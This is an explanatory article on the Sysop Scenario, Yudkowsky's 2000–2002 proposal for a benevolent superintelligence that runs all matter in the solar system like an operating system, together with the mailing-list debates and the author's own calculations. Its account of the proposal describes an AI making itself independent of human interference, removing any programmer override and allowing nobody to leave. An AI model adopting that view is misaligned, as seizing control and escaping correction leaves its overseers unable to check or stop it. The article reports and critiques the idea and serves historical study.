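# The Sysop Scenario: A Superintelligence as the World's Operating System

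## Where the idea came from and the terms it used

The Sysop Scenario describes how people might live once machines far more intelligent than humans exist. A benevolent machine of this kind, the Sysop, controls all the matter in the solar system much as an operating system controls a computer. People do what they like with themselves and their property, and the Sysop steps in only when somebody tries to do something to another person against that person's will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, began arguing for this arrangement on internet mailing lists in 2000, at age twenty, and described it at greater length the next year. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

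Computer users of the time knew a sysop, or system operator, as the person who ran a shared computer or a dial-up bulletin board. An ordinary user could open only her own files. The operator had root access, meaning an account with no restrictions, and could read any file, stop any program or lock out any user. Yudkowsky combined this role with that of the operating system, the program that runs beneath all the others and allocates memory and processor time. To write to the disk, a program normally sends the operating system a request from a fixed set, called the application programming interface or API, and the system carries it out or refuses. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, the post that opened the debate, suggested that even a person upgraded far beyond human intelligence might reach the outside world only through a "Sysop API". The comparison is imperfect because a user who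 disliked a sysop could switch to another bulletin board, while people under a Sysop would have no alternative.

### The lists and the Institute

Much of the argument took place on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and most of them were also libertarians. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Yudkowsky as a prominent member, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The movement had started with a magazine, *Extropy*. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the philosopher Max More and a friend, T.O. Morrow, published 50 copies of the first issue in the late summer of 1988.

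The magazine ran to seventeen issues. Reboil's *Extropy* lists their contents, and titles such as "Privately Produced Law", "Order Without Orderers" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'" give a fair idea of the magazine's politics. Readers used to such articles were a difficult audience for a plan to put everything under one authority. Some also tired of hearing about it. In September 2000 one member complained of "redundant descriptions of how wonderful the sysop will be", and Yudkowsky replied angrily on the list that nobody had appointed this critic to decide which proposals were hot air.

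Yudkowsky signed that reply as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit then only weeks old. According to a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, his earlier plan for reaching superintelligence, the Institute was created in July 2000 and had made much of the plan obsolete. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top level of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The list's subscribers therefore took superintelligence more or less for granted and could go straight to arguing about what it should do.

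Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a debate that January between More, Yudkowsky, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who had been one of the Sysop's sharper critics. By then Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

### What they expected to happen

The Sysop is hard to understand without knowing the future that Yudkowsky and his opponents both expected. As early as 1993, Price wrote in *Traversable Wormholes*, which also ran in *Extropy*, that "we" expected nanotechnology, uploading and AI to arrive within a few years of one another, a period "often dubbed the Singularity". Yudkowsky used "Singularity" more narrowly, to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

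Nanotechnology here means manufacturing with molecule-sized machines that place atoms where the designer wants them. Yudkowsky thought a smart enough AI could develop it quickly. The AI would work out how proteins fold, design proteins that act as tiny machines, order the matching DNA from a commercial laboratory, and have another laboratory make the proteins from that DNA. The delay would be the time the laboratories took to deliver.

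An upload is a mind running on a computer instead of a brain. In the method Yudkowsky described, a microscopic robot enters the brain, studies one neuron until it can predict everything the neuron does, and then takes over its job. Once this has been done for every neuron, the person's mind runs on hardware, in principle without having lost consciousness. For the hardware, he adopted Drexler's design for a mechanical computer made of molecular rods. One kilogram of it would perform about 10²¹ operations a second, roughly ten thousand times his upper estimate for a human brain.

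Uploading also makes the word "sysop" apt, because whoever controls the computer on which a person runs can pause, copy or rewrite that person, just as an operator with root access can do to a file. An upload lacks the resistance a physical body offers to other people and has only the protection the underlying system provides.

The timing came from the idea of a seed AI, a program designed to understand and improve its own design. Each improvement would leave it better at making the next one. If the improvements compounded fast enough, the result would be a hard takeoff, a rise from human level or below to superintelligence in days or hours. People would have no time to deliberate, so the goals the program started with would matter enormously. In March 2000, Yudkowsky called a seed AI with Sysop instructions before 2015 "a realistic possibility".

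### Friendliness, goals and the singleton

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so however much it rewrites itself. He ruled out any design that depended on keeping the AI stupid or misinformed, because it would stop working once the AI became more capable. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, so it would need to have the right goals.

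The 2001 glossary describes a Friendly AI, as seen from the outside, as one that does what people ask as long as the request hurts nobody else, and that causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration. The word "involuntary" makes the test of harm depend on the will of the person affected, which Yudkowsky calls "volition", so the definition of Friendliness already contains the Sysop's rule. The Sysop Scenario puts an AI of this kind in control of everything.

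Yudkowsky (2000) drew the connection more loosely in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto revised in April 2001. He wrote that the forces released by superintelligence would overwhelm human differences as a tidal wave overwhelms a pond. Under "volition-based Friendliness", those forces might still respect individual choices, and if they respected anyone's, they would respect everyone's.

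A supergoal is something such an AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it expects it to serve another goal. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who needs a wet sponge dunks a dry one in water only to make it wet. The 2001 paper treats the Sysop Scenario as a subgoal, worth pursuing only if its predicted results are good. The first Friendly AI above human level, which Yudkowsky called the Transition Guide, would make the decision and might choose a Sysop or something else.

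Later writers more often use Bostrom's more general term "singleton", which means a single decision-making authority at the highest level that no rival can challenge. A world government strong enough to put down any rebellion would be a singleton, and so would a dictator with an invincible army. The Sysop is a singleton that is a machine and gets its power from running the environment everyone lives in.

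### Egan's *Diaspora*

Yudkowsky drew on *Diaspora*, a late-1990s novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan, for a picture of uploaded life. In the novel, nearly all humans are uploads, called citizens, who live in polises. A polis is a computer, perhaps a few metres across, that houses a self-governing community. Egan gives no population, but Yudkowsky guessed trillions or more. Each polis runs its own operating system, and together the polises form a loose Coalition. A minority, the "fleshers", have kept biological bodies and stayed on Earth. Some of them are heavily modified, and others are much like people now. Yudkowsky also borrowed Egan's word for the mass move into the machines, the Introdus.

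Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that this novel had started him thinking about volitional models, or futures built around what each person wills. But he did not accept Egan's political arrangement, which has many polises and nothing above them. Egan does not explain what keeps the peace between the polises, and Yudkowsky based much of his case for a single authority on that omission.

### Active shields and nanarchy

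The idea of leaving protection to machines was well over a decade old by 2000. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, described the danger of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever material they find. Drexler proposed the active shield, an automated defence made of nanomachines that would seek out and destroy dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

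The idea suited the Extropians because it seemed to make prohibition unnecessary. In *POLITICS: Re: Avoiding nuclear anarchy*, a reply to Bostrom on the list, Grant (1997) asked whether a world that bans nanotechnology while small groups of fanatics develop it anyway is safer than one where everybody has "numerous layers of active shields". Grant plainly preferred the shields, and argued that a ban gives people a false sense of security and so keeps them from building real defences.

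"Nanarchy" extends the idea from defence to policing. Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary N* credits the word to the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots, "without any human control". The same glossary defines a "nanarchist" differently, as a person who gets round government control to use nanotechnology. The twelfth issue of *Extropy* carried a forum on nanarchy, subtitled "Automated police & defense systems", by Hanson, Drexler, Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and a contributor named Dinkelacker.

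Sandberg (2001) was probably referring to that forum when he told the list, in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, that an *Extropy* article on nanarchy had already covered much of this ground. He called it an article, but he was recalling it from memory, and nothing else in the magazine's contents list has "nanarchy" in its title.

Sandberg was right that the problem was old. Active shields, nanarchy and the Sysop were all proposed in response to technology that might let a few people kill everyone else, and nanarchy and the Sysop were also meant to avoid leaving the policing to humans. Their mechanisms are less alike. An active shield is one object among others in the world. There can be many of them, with different owners, and any of them can be defeated. A nanarchy, by Miller's definition, is a police force without people, and its machines need not be clever. Somebody would presumably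 have to write the law before switching them on.

Every action would pass through the Sysop, so it could stop an attack by declining the request, without a fight. It would have to be a very capable mind to judge what counts as a violation and understand what people are asking for. In Yudkowsky's glossary entry, it also does whatever the inhabitants ask within the rules, up to making them superintelligent themselves. Drexler does not seem to have objected to this alternative to his own proposal, since the 2001 paper opens with a few lines of praise from him.

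### The first appearance of the word, and what followed

The earliest use of "Sysop" in this sense appears to be in Yudkowsky's post of 12 March 2000, though the word may well be older. He was writing to D. den Otter, a list member who thought advanced technology would probably kill everybody sooner or later and wanted to gather a group of people and upload them all at the same moment. Yudkowsky instead proposed a "Sysop Mind" that would let den Otter upload and upgrade but not harm anyone else.

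The phrase appears mid-paragraph without a definition. Perhaps anyone who had used a bulletin board would have understood it, or perhaps den Otter had seen it before. Yudkowsky began the post by recalling that the two of them had discussed AI and uploading "a few months back" in very long messages, and had stopped for no particular reason. If "Sysop" was used earlier, it was most likely in that exchange.

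The post does not use some of the later vocabulary, including the term Friendly AI. It describes a mind with "momentum" that carries out its instructions "for lack of anything better to do". Within days, Yudkowsky and den Otter had agreed on what they disagreed about. Yudkowsky's list of the points in dispute began with whether a purely selfish person would do better to attempt uploading or to help design a Sysop Mind. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, den Otter (2000) replied on 15 March that this "pretty much sums it up".

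The main dates after that are these:

- March 2000: Yudkowsky and den Otter argue over the Sysop Mind on the Extropians list.
- July 2000: The Singularity Institute comes into being.
- 18 April 2001: A draft of *Creating Friendly AI* starts to circulate among transhumanists.
- 15 June 2001: The Institute publishes version 1.0, with a section on the Sysop Scenario.
- 3 August 2001: Sandberg attacks the Sysop on the Extropians list as a new version of the enlightened despot.
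- December 2001: The dispute continues on SL4 under the subject line "Sysop yet again", and one participant writes on the Institute's behalf that it "is not about building a Sysop".
- June 2002: The Sysop comes up for argument again.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky's paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes that an AI act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and had grown up farther together.

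## How the Sysop was meant to work

The fullest account of how the Sysop would operate is a few pages late in the 2001 paper, with the most specific rules in two footnotes. Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts add detail, usually in answer to awkward questions. He called such answers his "best guesses" about what a Friendly AI would do, and he closes the paper's account by admitting that all of it may be fundamentally wrong.

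### From the first Friendly AI to the offer

Yudkowsky gave the sequence of events in reply to a common worry, that the Singularity would be kind only to the rich. It assumes a hard takeoff and has four steps:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by whatever route takes the least time in the physical world.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanomachines, or with something smaller if physics allows it.
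4. Everyone alive gets a choice. A person can upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay on Earth, perhaps only for a while to think about it.

Six billion was roughly the world's population at the time. Money plays no part in this, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology does not need anyone's money.

By the time people were offered a choice, the Sysop's machinery would already be everywhere. They could choose how to live under the Sysop, but not whether to have one. In September 2000, Yudkowsky told a list member, Samantha Atkins, that the Sysop would "of course" invent nanotechnology and become independent of human interference. It would remove the interference but leave the humans alone, since harming them would defeat its purpose. Its makers would not keep a way to overrule it. When den Otter asked in March 2000 who would monitor the Sysop, Yudkowsky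 replied that he had considered a "programmer override", but thought the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of doing without one.

Samantha Atkins (2000), in *Re: Transparency and IP*, complained that the scenario seemed to assume everybody would want to live "onto the chips". She wanted the option of having a body and working in the physical world, and expected that some people would never make a home in a virtual one. The fourth step allows for people who refuse. Yudkowsky called them "pedestrians", a term he got from an acquaintance for people who keep to human limits and twentieth-century technology when they could have more. He wrote that pedestrians are slow, but they have rights and "you can't just run them over".

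He thought the Earth might become their reserve, and suggested they could fairly keep it if the fraction of humanity that stayed behind was at least as large as the Earth's tiny fraction of the solar system's mass. He did not work out the number. Robert Bradbury, another list member, put the Earth's mass at 5.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is about 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets. On that basis, about 13 million people would have to stay. If the Sun's mass is included, a few tens of thousands would be enough.

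The Sysop would keep a presence on the reserve, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes". Yudkowsky gave three examples of what it would prevent there: launching a "hell polis", a sealed computer whose rulers torture the minds inside; absorbing the other people on Earth; and creating an AI that can suffer on a home computer. He did not list ordinary assault, and it is unclear whether the Sysop would stop a punch. The general rule against involuntary pain suggests that it would. But Yudkowsky also thought that unmodified human bodies could probably stay free of Sysop machinery. In that case, a person could throw a punch without the Sysop's permission, and the Sysop would have to block it from outside the body.

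### The laser and the error message

Enforcement would be simpler for uploads and for anything built with the new technology, because every physical change would start as a request. Most requests would succeed, and Yudkowsky told den Otter that the Sysop would stay invisible unless the user wanted otherwise. Nobody would have to accept its help with larger projects. In December 2001, Yudkowsky said a person could rewire her own mind unaided, though he advised against it.

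In one example, Yudkowsky suggests that the interface might become transparent for a man who hates the appearance of interference. The man owns some pieces of mass and can do whatever he likes with them. Say he tells one to become a table and later a telescope. The Sysop carries out each command without showing itself, and he may forget that it is there. Then he tells the mass to become a laser aimed at someone else's house. This command also goes through the Sysop, since the matter can't change shape any other way. The Sysop recognises an attack on someone who has not agreed to it, so it doesn't carry out the command and returns an "illegal operation" error.

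Readers in 2001 would have recognised the phrase from Microsoft Windows, which displayed it when shutting down a program because of an error. The Sysop is milder, since Yudkowsky describes only the one command failing and doesn't mention a fine, a trial or the loss of the mass. In June 2002, he saw no moral difference between giving an error message to someone who points a gun at him and threatening that person with life in prison, except that the error message works better and involves no retribution. Den Otter had worried that a rule against harming others would leave him defenceless, and Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop would defend him.

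In the example, the Sysop refuses when the man tries to make the laser, before he can fire it. But Brian Atkins (2001), defending the scenario as a member of the Singularity Institute in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, said that it does not stop people from handling dangerous technologies and only limits their use against others. So the man could presumably have a laser that pointed at an asteroid, or at your house if you wanted it demolished. If he built it facing the asteroid and then tried to turn it around, the Sysop could refuse to let him.

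The Sysop was meant to stop a man from burning your house down without changing his desire to do it. In *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, Leitl (2002), a persistent critic of the scenario, distinguished a "hard bound", where you try to do something and cannot, from a "soft bound", where the system adjusts your mind so that you never want to try. Yudkowsky accepted the hard bound and called the soft one "pure evil and grossly unnecessary". He added that the Sysop could do its work by obeying and refusing, usually without any "corrective action".

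Yudkowsky was uneasy about the laser example. He wrote in the same footnote that it "sounds like a child's fantasy", which he took as a sign of too little imagination. He kept it to make the point that a being that can do anything does not have to meddle.

### How the Sysop would recognise a violation

The Sysop has to refuse a harmful request before the harm occurs, so it must know what the request will lead to. The sources are much vaguer about this than about the error message. In December 2001, Yudkowsky listed several possible reasons why nobody could hurt anybody else. The Sysop might predict a violation. Fixed low-level rules might not permit the interaction, as in the "Unix Scenario" of Gordon Worley, another list member, where the controlling layer has no consciousness. Or the first friendly superintelligence might have made "quiet adjustments" to the laws of physics. Yudkowsky asked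 what difference it made, "except to human psychology", but it makes some difference to the engineering, because a fixed rule needs a definition of harm that works without a mind to interpret it. He said he found Worley's version less plausible.

Yudkowsky was more definite the following May. He wrote that an act that violates someone's volition should be easy to detect because it requires manipulating that person's private property. The laser would then be an easy case. The man owns the mass, but the beam would cross from his property to your house. The Sysop could refuse on those grounds with little insight into his motives.

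Leitl doubted that the Sysop could run on so few resources. He argued that the consequences of an action may take seconds or years to appear, so the Sysop would have to simulate the whole world to judge each act. The simulation would have to run about a million times faster than people now live, and each inhabitant would need a watcher smarter than they were. The Sysop's copies also could not stay synchronized, because light takes minutes or hours to cross the distances involved. Leitl's "off-the cuff" estimate was that the Sysop would use at least about 90 per cent of all available resources.

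Yudkowsky replied that perfect prediction might be convenient but that he did not see why it was necessary. If you choose an action so subtle that the Sysop cannot tell whether it is good or bad for you, "it's your own lookout". Even if Leitl's figure was right, he argued, citizens would have 10⁵¹ bytes of memory instead of 10⁵², which he thought would feel more like a 2 per cent overhead than a 90 per cent one. He seems to have been comparing the exponents. That is fair if the benefit people get from their resources grows only with the logarithm of the amount, but he gave no argument that it does.

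Brian Atkins suggested a different way to reduce the Sysop's workload. It could run anything unfamiliar inside itself to find out what it does, then keep the result as a "recipe" so it wouldn't have to repeat the work. It could also station copies of itself in new places as the inhabited region grew. Atkins thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most complex individual it protected. That is probably too low, because the Sysop would need to out-think any group of its clients in case they conspired, as Jim Fehlinger had pointed out on the list in March 2001. Yudkowsky's version handles this problem better, because he imagined the Sysop as the largest mind in its civilisation "by several orders of magnitude".

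### SysopMatter and skins

None of this would work if people could get matter that the Sysop did not control. Justin Corwin asked on the list in March 2001 why he could not simply leave "sysopian space". Yudkowsky asked what he would build the starship from. It would have to be matter from the solar system, all of which would be "SysopMatter", matter that obeys its owner but also contains the Sysop's machinery. The machinery would stay hidden unless the owner wanted it to show or tried to attack someone. The upload aboard the starship would probably be SysopMatter too. At Alpha Centauri, the traveller would build things with SysopMatter tools, which would produce more SysopMatter. The Sysop's territory would therefore grow with every journey, whether or not the traveller intended it.

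Fehlinger asked whether one person, two friends, or everybody together could leave the Sysop for good. Yudkowsky answered only for a case he considered totally implausible, a catastrophe big enough to break the whole arrangement. The superintelligence would then conclude that the Sysop Scenario had failed and stop acting as a Sysop, and people could go "Sysop-free". The reply about the starship suggests that nobody could leave in normal times. Brian Atkins said the Sysop could also be removed by convincing it that its own removal was the most Friendly action.

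Inside the territory, people could live by rules of their own choosing. In software, a skin changes how a program looks without changing what it does. A "Sysop skin" is a more ambitious version, a virtual operating system on top of the real one, where a community lives much as Egan's citizens live in a polis. Brian Atkins expected that some people would use skins to form governments or societies and others would keep to themselves. He likened the bottom layer to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top. However, Americans can amend their constitution, while people under a Sysop could only try to persuade it.

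A skin cannot allow anything the Sysop forbids, but it can presumably forbid its members things the Sysop would allow, if they have agreed to the rules. If someone writes a skin that lets its owner create and abuse another mind, Yudkowsky writes, "the underlying operating system will step in". He does not say whether members must always be free to leave, but a post of March 2001 suggests that they must, at least as a rule. In it, he imagined people living inside a television series and said that they would have to remember enough of the outside world to give "continuous informed consent".

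He did not expect skins to come about, since such communities did not seem to him "strange enough to represent a real future". He included them mainly to show that differences between communities would not remove the Sysop's underlying protection.

### Dividing the solar system

Since the Sysop recognises attacks partly by whose property they touch, it has to know who owns what. Equal division was part of the idea from the start, and in March 2000 Yudkowsky described the Sysop as sharing resources equally among uploads and applying "other commonsense rules", which he did not list. But equal shares are hard to maintain when people can copy themselves. If the Sysop redivided the solar system for each new arrival, the people who copied themselves fastest would soon hold nearly all of it between them. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might clone itself into "abject poverty" three subjective seconds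 after the Singularity.

His solution, given in a footnote, is to divide the available mass once, among the people alive at the time of the Singularity. From then on, the Sysop only keeps track of property rights. Anyone who creates a new citizen must also transfer to it at least one "Minimum Living Space", or MLS, from their own holdings. The single division protects everyone else from a person who copies herself without limit, and the minimum protects her copies.

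A calculation shows why the copies need protection, though its figures are not Yudkowsky's. The planets have a combined mass of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms. Each of six billion equal shares would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, roughly the mass of a rocky asteroid 65 kilometres across. Suppose that one owner copies herself and gives the copy half her share, and that she and every copy do the same in each later round. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ of them, and each holds 4.5 × 10¹⁷ / 2ⁿ kilograms. That is about 1.6 kilograms each after 58 rounds and less than one kilogram after 59.

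If they run a million times faster than humans and each round takes a day of their time, they get there in about five seconds by an outside clock. Adding the Sun gives the family only about nine more rounds, using the 10³³ grams that Yudkowsky once took as a round figure for the solar system. A kilogram each is not necessarily poverty, since a kilogram of Drexler's mechanical computer would run some ten thousand human brains. But the family could keep copying itself, and after another 14 rounds each copy would have too little to run even one.

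Yudkowsky had suggested that something like this could happen within hours. Samantha Atkins disagreed, writing that physical processes have speed limits and that dismantling a solar system and building with it takes time. She was surely right about the construction time, but it affects only how soon the matter becomes usable. A family that doubles every subjective day would very quickly use up any such supply.

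The minimum stops the process at a level whose comfort depends on the size of an MLS, which Yudkowsky defined by what it should provide. In the footnote, it might be enough computing power to run at full speed as a transhuman, forming new memories, until the universe collapses or mining probes return from Alpha Centauri. In March 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that the solar system held "billions if not quadrillions" of MLS for each living person. With the share worked out above, a billion would make one MLS about 450,000 tonnes, and a quadrillion would make it 450 kilograms. The copying owner could complete 29 rounds in the first case, giving her a family of more than 500 million, and 49 in the second. In either case, none of her copies would then have an MLS to spare.

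Yudkowsky wanted a higher minimum for some copies. A copy with a right to reproduce should start with ten MLS, and one with an urge to reproduce should probably start with a thousand, or perhaps a thousandth of its creator's wealth. He wrote that creating such a being with one MLS probably "comes under the heading of child abuse". He thought the MLS might also become the unit of currency, worth about a dollar. But the paper also allows that computing power might grow faster than people could copy themselves, which would make a minimum unnecessary.

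A new citizen is fully independent from the start. Having created someone, Yudkowsky wrote, gives "no moral right whatsoever to command or coerce". A person who wants to run a copy of herself for a while and then merge with it must decide this beforehand and stick to it when she finds that she is the copy. The transferred MLS gives this independence a physical basis. A mind that someone creates inside his own computer would belong to him under the property test alone, but if the mind must own the matter it runs on, he cannot torture it without touching somebody else's property.

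Owning matter in this system means less than some people on the list wanted. Yudkowsky wrote that you own your "computronium", matter turned into the best possible computer, and control it through the Sysop's interface. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected within the hour that if *his* nanobots had made *his* computronium, nobody else should be able to refuse him its use. Owners today are also forbidden to aim weapons at their neighbours, but they have direct physical control of their things, whereas under a Sysop that control would always be indirect.

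Yudkowsky said little about how the Sysop would handle disputes over ownership. The footnote provides for "tracking property rights," but he does not say what happens to the houses and land that people owned before the division, or whether a kilogram of Jupiter's hydrogen counts the same as a kilogram of carbon. The offer ties the six-billionth share to uploading, while the footnote divides the mass among all six billion people, so it is unclear whether a pedestrian owns anything beyond a place on Earth. He also does not say whether a couple on the reserve would need an MLS before having a baby. In May 2002, the topics Wei Dai suggested for the Extropians to discuss still included how a Sysop should allocate resources among its "users."

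## The case for a single authority

Yudkowsky expected the Transition Guide to choose a Sysop because he did not believe that a world of many independent polises would stay peaceful or humane. He objected that freedom, immortality and wealth would not be enough to keep Egan's citizens at peace, since a single aggressor could start a war. His 2001 paper gives two arguments against such a world, one about aggression and one about cruelty. A year earlier, he had given den Otter a third argument, which applied even to someone who cared only about himself.

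### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky imagined a world in which every seed AI that passes human level becomes the operating system of its own polis, and people live under whichever definition of Friendliness they like. The AIs arrive one after another. Most are good, and the occasional "evil solipsist AI" harms only those inside its own polis. The sequence ends when an "evil aggressor AI" eventually arrives and swallows everyone in the solar system whom no existing superintelligence protects.

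He gave no numbers, but the argument can be written as a formula. If each new AI has a probability *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that the first *n* include no aggressor is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 AIs and 0.7 per cent after 500. A smaller *p* only delays the first aggressor. At one in 10,000, the chance of at least one aggressor reaches 50 per cent after about 6,900 AIs.

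This assumes that each AI's risk is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Whoever built the 200th AI would presumably copy a design that had already worked. Suppose the AIs share a design that has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, no AI turns hostile; otherwise, each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The average risk per AI is still 1 per cent, but the chance that none of 500 AIs turns hostile is now about 50 per cent. Or suppose that builders learn, so that each AI is half as likely to be hostile as the one before. If the risk from the first is 1 per cent, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent, however many AIs follow.

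The formula also ignores the earlier AIs' ability to stop an aggressor. By the time one appeared, it might face dozens of friendly superintelligences with a head start, which is a large advantage among minds that improve themselves. If they stopped 99 of every 100 aggressors in time, the chance of surviving 500 AIs would be about 95 per cent. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that AIs which inspect every new mind and stop the bad ones are together doing a Sysop's job.

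The danger extends to everybody only if attack also beats defence. In Yudkowsky's own version, the aggressor gets only the people outside the "impregnable defenses" of an existing superintelligence. If those defences hold, the citizens of the earlier polises survive, and the losses are limited to pedestrians on Earth and anyone else without a polis. He noted that offensive weapons had advanced faster than defensive ones in the twentieth century, and that no present-day shield would withstand a direct nuclear hit. He wrote only that it "could go either way" at the limits of technology.

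A Sysop avoids repeated draws because it allows no later rivals. But creating the Sysop is itself a draw, probably by the least experienced builders, and if the Sysop turns out hostile, no other polis will be left to resist it. Den Otter also saw that the risk may continue once the Sysop is running, since the longer anything exists, the more chances it has to go wrong. If a Sysop had a fixed chance of going bad each century, the same formula would apply, with *n* as the number of centuries.

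Yudkowsky thought the danger would pass quickly. If the Sysop did not turn on people "in the first few hours", he wrote, they would be safe forever. He expected it to finish all the reasoning relevant to its basic goals fairly early, and to make later revisions only "within the sixth decimal place". Den Otter replied that a few hours might be millions of years from the Sysop's point of view, which is plenty of time to change beyond recognition.

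Yudkowsky's answer makes mathematical sense, because a risk that shrinks fast enough adds up to a small total. But the same answer could apply to the polises, if their builders learn from experience. To keep his deck-of-cards argument, he needs a reason why the risk would shrink this way inside one mind but not across many. The best reason available is that in the polis world everyone picks their own definition of Friendliness. Some people will want something cruel, and better engineering would only help them get it.

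### The hell polis

The second argument assumes the opposite, that defence beats attack. Each polis is then safe from its neighbours, but nobody outside can rescue the victims of a hell polis, whose rulers, Yudkowsky wrote, might torture "countless trillions". He thought this moral problem was even worse than the first.

An aggressor ends the sequence, so what matters is the chance of ever meeting one, but evil solipsists leave everybody else alone, so the sequence goes on and they accumulate. If 1 per cent of polises are cruel, a thousand polises will include about ten cruel ones and ten thousand will include about a hundred, and the additional good polises won't help the people in the cruel ones.

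If attack beats defence, an aggressor eventually destroys everyone it can reach, but if defence wins, no one can stop cruelty behind a defender's walls. The Sysop was supposed to avoid both problems by having people live in software. Attack might beat defence in physical reality, Yudkowsky told den Otter, "but not in software". He had in mind something like Java, a programming language whose programs run in an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. He blamed past breakouts from Java on human mistakes, and expected a superintelligence that knew all the laws of physics to build an environment no other superintelligence could crack. The inhabitants of such an environment couldn't attack one another or shut out the system running it.

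The dilemma leaves some middle ground, because defence can have a greater or smaller advantage over attack. Suppose that breaking into a polis takes *k* times that polis's resources. If there are *N* polises of equal size, and *k* is greater than 1 but no greater than *N* − 1, a lone aggressor can't conquer its neighbour, but enough of the others acting together can force open a cruel polis. With a hundred polises and *k* equal to 20, any twenty of the others could carry out the rescue.

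That middle ground is precarious. It disappears if one polis can grow twentyfold by taking unclaimed matter. The rescuers have to find out what is happening inside a cruel polis and care enough to act, and any twenty polises that can free its victims can also conquer an innocent one. They would also arrive late, and for minds running a million times faster than humans, an hour's delay means more than a century of torture. The other polises could do better by inspecting each new one before its defences were complete, but somebody would then have to watch every builder in the solar system, which is already much of what Yudkowsky wanted.

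Having a system underneath everyone does not settle what it should forbid. A critic of *The Elysium Proposal*, a plan on LessWrong for giving people separate utopias, considers a clever AI that wants to hurt a man named Steve. The AI is forbidden to torture any mind it creates, and every such mind must enthusiastically consent to being created. The critic argues that the AI could still hurt Steve by designing a mind that satisfies both rules. The Sysop would have an advantage here because it could judge such a case for itself, without relying on two fixed rules. But if its own goals were cruel, the whole solar system would be a hell polis, with nobody outside to attempt a rescue.

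The Sysop was only a subgoal. Yudkowsky wrote that his reason for favouring one would disappear if someone showed that neither problem existed or that a Sysop would not help. It would also disappear if the frustration of people who "just plain hate Sysops" outweighed that of the people in hell polises, which he evidently did not expect.

### The peace treaty

Den Otter wanted to survive and regarded altruism as a leftover of evolution, so he was unlikely to support a Sysop for the sake of strangers in a hell polis. Yudkowsky therefore argued from den Otter's own goals, starting with the plan for simultaneous uploading.

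Yudkowsky imagined den Otter's group as a thousand people who upload, grow on independent hardware and "fight it out in space". If the laws of physics give defence an absolute advantage, all of them will be safe, but he thought this extraordinarily unlikely. If attack has the advantage, they will fight until one Power, the list's word for a godlike superintelligence, holds everything. He argued that the prize would not justify the risk, because nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass, so the group would want a peace treaty. They could not trust a human judge, or any process made up of humans, to enforce it. The clever thing would be to build the Sysop that Yudkowsky proposed, which would keep them from harming each other and divide the resources equally.

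A pseudonymous list member, sayke, asked about personally becoming the treaty. Yudkowsky answered, "I don't trust you," and added that he could not see sayke's source code and almost certainly would not trust it if he could. He wanted the enforcer to be a tool with no interests of its own, though he admitted that the distinction between a tool and an agent was "essentially subjective".

Within an hour he had told the list that a Sysop Mind had at least a 30 per cent chance of working, while uploading without one had no more than a 0.1 per cent chance of working for any given person. He compared the options to two boxes, one with a 30 per cent chance of survival and the other with 0.1 per cent, and told his readers to "Think like an AI" and pick the larger number.

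Comparing the probabilities is enough only if both boxes contain the same thing, and the second contains far more. Let *u* be what a thousandth of the solar system is worth to you and *U* what the whole is worth. On average, the Sysop option is worth 0.3*u* and fighting is worth 0.001*U*, so fighting is better if *U* is more than 300 times *u*. If enjoyment is proportional to mass, *U* is 1,000 times *u*, and fighting is worth more than three times as much as the Sysop option. The argument therefore depends on Yudkowsky's remark about mass and fun.

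The smaller each person's share, the stronger the remark has to be. If enjoyment grows as some power of mass, then with a thousand people sharing, the exponent must be below about 0.83. This is a modest assumption, since it means that doubling your mass gives you less than about 1.8 times the enjoyment. But Yudkowsky's Sysop would divide the solar system among six billion people, which requires an exponent of about 0.25 or less. At 0.25, you would need sixteen times the mass to double your enjoyment.

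On 18 March, Yudkowsky gave figures for this larger division. He put the chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with through AI at 10 to 70 per cent, and the chance of getting 10⁵⁶ through uploading at between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The expected number of particles is therefore at most 7 × 10⁴⁶ for AI and at least 10⁴⁷ for uploading, so somebody who valued particles in strict proportion to their number would choose uploading even on the figures least favourable to it. When den Otter told him to think bigger, Yudkowsky replied "Knuthillions vs. knuthillions", which suggests he thought both amounts too vast for the difference to matter.

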